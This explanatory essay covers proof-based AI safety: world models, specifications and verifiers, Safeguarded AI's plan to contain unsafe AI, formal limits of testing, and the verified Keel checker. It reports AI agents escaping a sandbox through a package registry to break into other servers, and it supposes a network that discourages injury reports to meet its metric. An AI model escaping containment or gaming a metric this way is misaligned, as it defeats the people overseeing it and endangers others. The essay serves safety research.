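The proposal extends an older idea, proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in a 1998 thesis. One example is the small checker that Appel and colleagues built for Sparc programs. Their description of the processor gives a next state for every permitted instruction and none for a forbidden one. They define a program as safe if it can never reach a state that has no next state.

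Harm to people is much harder to define. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide the problem into three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least a reliable limit on the probability that it doesn't.

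Without a world model, people can verify only a system's outputs, not their effects. World models could range from a trained simulator that nobody understands to a model that someone has proved follows from the laws of physics.

David Dalrymple, the first author, later described a more modest goal in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Alignment with Awakening*. Safeguarded AI, a British research program Dalrymple used to lead, tries to prove that software written by an AI meets certain criteria, not that the AI itself is safe. The program treats unsafe AI "kind of like uranium" and keeps it in a container, where the AI writes both the software and the proof. People then take out and deploy only the software, which may include small neural networks that each do one job.

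### Why passing tests doesn't settle safety

Mathematical logic can explain why these researchers want proofs as well as tests. Some checks always finish, such as running a program on one input for a fixed number of steps and watching for a violation. The claim that every case passes such a check is a Π₁ ("pi one") statement, and the claim that at least one case passes is a Σ₁ ("sigma one") statement.

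The claim "This program never breaks the rule" is Π₁ because it covers every input and every number of steps. One violation is enough to refute it, but passing any finite number of tests doesn't prove it. The claim "This sentence has a proof" is Σ₁, so finding one proof is enough to show that it is true.

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, November 2026) uses this distinction to compare two events at OpenAI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment escaped and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers. In both cases, a model proposed candidates and a program checked them. An attacker needs to find only one exploit, and a mathematician only one proof, but a defender needs there to be no exploit at all.

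Better AI doesn't remove this asymmetry. Suppose a checker searches a program for violations, stops after a number of attempts that it can calculate in advance, and clears the program if it finds none. Kang and Kim prove that, under mild assumptions, the checker will clear infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the model that suggests the attacks. If it missed only finitely many, adding a table of those to the checker would give a procedure that correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe, which Turing's work on the halting problem rules out.

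We can still prove that a particular program is safe. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out a violation. Suppose a program writes to an 800-byte buffer with positions numbered 0 to 799. It starts at position 0, and each step moves to the next position or, from 799, back to 0. The position therefore stays between 0 and 799 however long the program runs, and the proof only has to check the starting position and a single step from any position in that range.

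Claims of this form also require less trust in the logic, which only has to be consistent. As an earlier example showed, a consistent system can prove some false statements, but it can't prove a false Π₁ statement. If it proved that a program never breaks a rule, but some run did break it, the system could also prove the violation by following that run step by step, and would contradict itself. Some requirements, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", don't have this form. No finite run can refute that one, because the answer might still come.

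Kang and Kim treat assurance as all or nothing, so a system with a perfect test record but no proof is "assured of nothing" about its next input. This standard is too strict for ordinary engineering. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate in similar conditions is probably below one per million miles. They add that this estimate may no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. Kang and Kim's standard makes more sense against attackers, who look for inputs that the tests missed.

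A system may be safe even though nobody will ever find a proof of it. Tegmark and Omohundro go too far when they argue that, because computers have finitely many states, there must be a way to violate any safety property that has no proof. In principle one could check every state, but Kang and Kim point out that a machine with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, and for a single kilobyte that number has 2,467 digits.

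### Seven premises

Once a checker has accepted a safety proof, Kang and Kim see four places where risk remains: the checker, the consistency of the logic, the definitions, and the link between the model and the deployed system. A finer division gives seven premises:

1. The logic is consistent. This rests on judgment in the end, since any proof of it needs a stronger theory.
2. The checker is sound. Proof can support this, as it does for con-leche, and so can testing and independent checkers.
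3. Someone ran the check on the right files. The theorem must be the one the recipient asked for, and it must be about the program that runs. Tests that compare files exactly can support this, but the recipient still has to trust whoever controls the computer.
4. The axioms hold. Mathematical axioms rest on judgment, and axioms about hardware or nature on testing.
5. The specification captures safety. This is a matter of judgment. Tests can expose gaps, for example when a deliberately broken program still meets the specification.
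6. The model matches the deployed system. Proof can reach down to the compiled bytes, as it does for xv6, but the physical device needs testing.
7. The model of the world is accurate. Testing supports the parts that people can measure, and judgment has to cover the rest. Proof can show only that one model follows from another.

### Keel: a narrow claim with strong support

Linux lets users add small programs, called eBPF programs, to the running operating-system kernel. A faulty one could compromise the whole computer, so Linux first analyzes each program and rejects it unless the analysis shows that it is safe. The analysis is cautious, so Linux also rejects some safe programs. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example:

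1. A program has an 800-byte buffer and writes u bytes at the start of it, where u is between 0 and 800.
2. It then writes at most 800 − u more bytes, starting at position u. The second write ends at u + (800 − u) = 800 at the latest, so it fits.
3. Linux tracks the range of each number separately. It works out that the starting position and the length are each between 0 and 800, but loses the connection between them. It concludes that the write might reach byte 1600 and rejects the program.

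Two recent extensions of Linux let users supply a proof in such cases. Linux builds a formula that combines what it has established about u with the claim that the write doesn't fit. A solver outside the operating-system kernel proves that no values satisfy the formula and records the proof in a certificate, which in this example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. A checker inside the kernel then checks the certificate.

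Everything now depends on the checker, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the existing one, which has about 5,000 lines of C. One of its rules for comparing products was correct for ordinary whole numbers but not for the fixed-size numbers in a computer. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, which is less than 0. The team used this flaw to build a 13-step certificate that "refuted" any formula. In their tests, Linux with the old checker accepted forged certificates.

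Keel is their replacement, and it comes with a proof in Lean. The proof covers every formula and every certificate, including malicious ones, and establishes three things:

- Keel accepts a certificate only if no values satisfy the formula.
- Keel's C code never does anything that C leaves undefined, and it releases all the memory it reserves.
- Keel's running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input, so an attacker can't tie up the computer with a small certificate.

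Keel may still reject a valid certificate, for instance when it runs out of memory, which makes it less convenient but not less safe. It checks certificates 1.3 times as fast as the old checker, so users give up little for the proof.

Keel's guarantee relies on Lean's logic and kernel. The theorems about the checker use only Lean's three standard axioms, and a supporting result about C uses two more. A 268-line program prints the verified code as C text, and a C compiler translates it, so users have to trust both. They also have to trust the team's definition of how C behaves and its description of the seven Linux functions that Keel calls. The team proved that its definition of C agrees with the CompCert project's. It also tested Keel on 64 million altered certificates without a crash, a hang or a memory leak.

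The specification leaves a larger gap. Keel's theorem is about the formula it receives, but Linux's analysis produces that formula, and Keel's proof doesn't cover the analysis. If the analysis left out a condition, Keel's result that the formula has no solution could be correct even though the program was unsafe. "Safe" also has a limited meaning here, mainly that a program stays within its own memory and finishes. A program that passes could still discard network traffic that its owner needs. But because the claim is so limited, nobody has to model anything outside the computer.

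Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini helped write Keel's proofs and the checker itself, which Tegmark and Omohundro's rule would forbid. This seems fine for the checker, since Lean's kernel checked the proofs about it. But the AI tools also helped write two parts of the trusted base, the printing program and the definition of C. The printing program has no proof, so people should read it carefully.

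### A neural network that acts in the world

Suppose a company wants to prove that a large neural network will never cause anyone serious harm while running a laboratory. The network orders supplies, operates equipment and gives instructions to staff.

The company could use the same logic and checker as Keel's developers. It could compare files to confirm that the network in the theorem is the one it is running, but any further training would change the network and require a new proof.

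Finding a proof may be impossible in practice. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that deployed systems would generally not be neural networks, because they considered their inner workings too messy to verify easily. They proposed using networks to discover algorithms and then having AI rewrite the algorithms as ordinary code.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the research program's revised plan from May 2026, describes another option for networks that control physical equipment. AI can learn a function that assigns a number to each state of the equipment, and a checker can confirm that the number keeps falling until the equipment reaches a stable state. This works only if engineers have a good model of the equipment, as they may for a power grid. Nobody has such a model of a laboratory's staff.

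The proof would also need axioms about nature. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Those facts would have to come from experiments. The model of the system would have to cover any new programs the network wrote and ran, and the world model would have to cover how people respond to the network's messages.

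Nobody can predict people's behavior exactly, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model allow a set of possible behaviors and that the verifier require safety for all of them. This could work well for a robot that must stop before it hits someone, whichever way the person moves. It is less useful for a system that talks to people. If the set includes every possible response to a message, some responses will lead to harm, so no system that sends messages can pass. If whoever builds the model leaves out the worst responses, the proof relies on their judgment about how people behave.

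The company might still prove that the network never sends the laboratory's DNA synthesizer a sequence from a fixed list, because this is a claim about the network's outputs. To prove that nobody comes to harm, it would also need a specification of harm and a model of the people involved, and both would rest mainly on judgment.

### Adding up the doubts

Call the probability that a premise is false the doubt about that premise. If all seven premises hold, the system is safe, so it can be unsafe only if at least one of them is false. This gives a simple limit, which mathematicians call the union bound:

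```
P(unsafe) ≤ d1 + d2 + d3 + d4 + d5 + d6 + d7
```

Here d1 to d7 are the seven doubts. The bound holds even if the premises tend to fail together. The figures in this table are purely illustrative:

| Premise | Narrow claim about software | Network running a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The logic is consistent | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| The checker is sound | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Someone checked the right files | 0.1% | 0.1% |
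| The axioms hold | 0.01% | 1% |
| The specification captures safety | 0.5% | 20% |
| The model matches the system | 1% | 5% |
| The world model is accurate | 0.1% | 20% |
| Total doubt, at most | About 1.7% | About 46% |

With these figures, the chance that at least one of the laboratory's premises is false lies between 20%, the largest single doubt, and 46%, the sum of the doubts. If the premises were independent, it would be about 40%. A checker a hundred times more reliable would lower the sum by a hundredth of a percentage point, whereas halving the doubt about the specification would lower it by ten points. Ammann similarly expects that as AI produces more proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

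The total is an upper limit, because a system may behave well even if a premise is false. But it would be too low if the list omitted a premise. The doubt about the checker should be higher if the proof comes from an AI trained to get proofs accepted.

Even a small doubt about the world model matters when a system runs for a long time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports safety with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a step takes a minute and ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. A monitor can help by checking whether the model's assumptions still hold and switching to a simpler backup system if they don't.

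### Can anyone specify harm?

The most serious objection to proof-based safety is that nobody can write the specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues explain why this is difficult. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person and the situation, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but that would require a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

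Measurable substitutes for safety tend to fail when a capable system optimizes for them. For example, the number of injuries that staff report may be a good guide to safety in an ordinary laboratory, but a network required to keep that number low could do so by discouraging reports. The proof that the network meets its specification would still be valid, even though people were getting hurt.

Other critics doubt the world model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This worry seems minor because current theories are extremely accurate under everyday conditions, and a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. The paper also quotes a broader objection, that hard guarantees are impossible for adaptive systems in unpredictable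 surroundings.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, though an explicit assumption can still be wrong. They also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't follow, because a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen, while a planner needs only one plan that works and can choose one that avoids whatever it can't predict.

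Many useful guarantees don't require a definition of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a guarantee that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Engineers can state such requirements precisely, and meeting each one blocks a route that an attacker or a dangerous AI might otherwise use. Other routes stay open. A synthesizer that can't make any known pathogen on a list could still make a new one, and someone could still get past a verified login system by talking an employee into handing over a password.

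The Safeguarded AI program has moved toward guarantees of this kind. ARIA, which funds the program, reports in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the program gave up developing its own specialized AI because general models were improving so quickly. The program's leading idea for a test case was a verified firewall to protect systems such as power grids and air traffic control. The original plan also sought consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely and has made cybersecurity the initial focus. A good precedent is an American military research program in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

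Dalrymple's plan to keep the AI in a container relies on both the container and the proofs about the software that comes out. Kang and Kim observe that a sandbox replaces a claim about the program inside with the claim that every way out goes through the barrier. That claim is much easier to specify than the absence of harm, but people can still get the model wrong. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a package registry, a server that supplied them with software. The tests had treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim conclude that a proof about the sandbox as tested would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.
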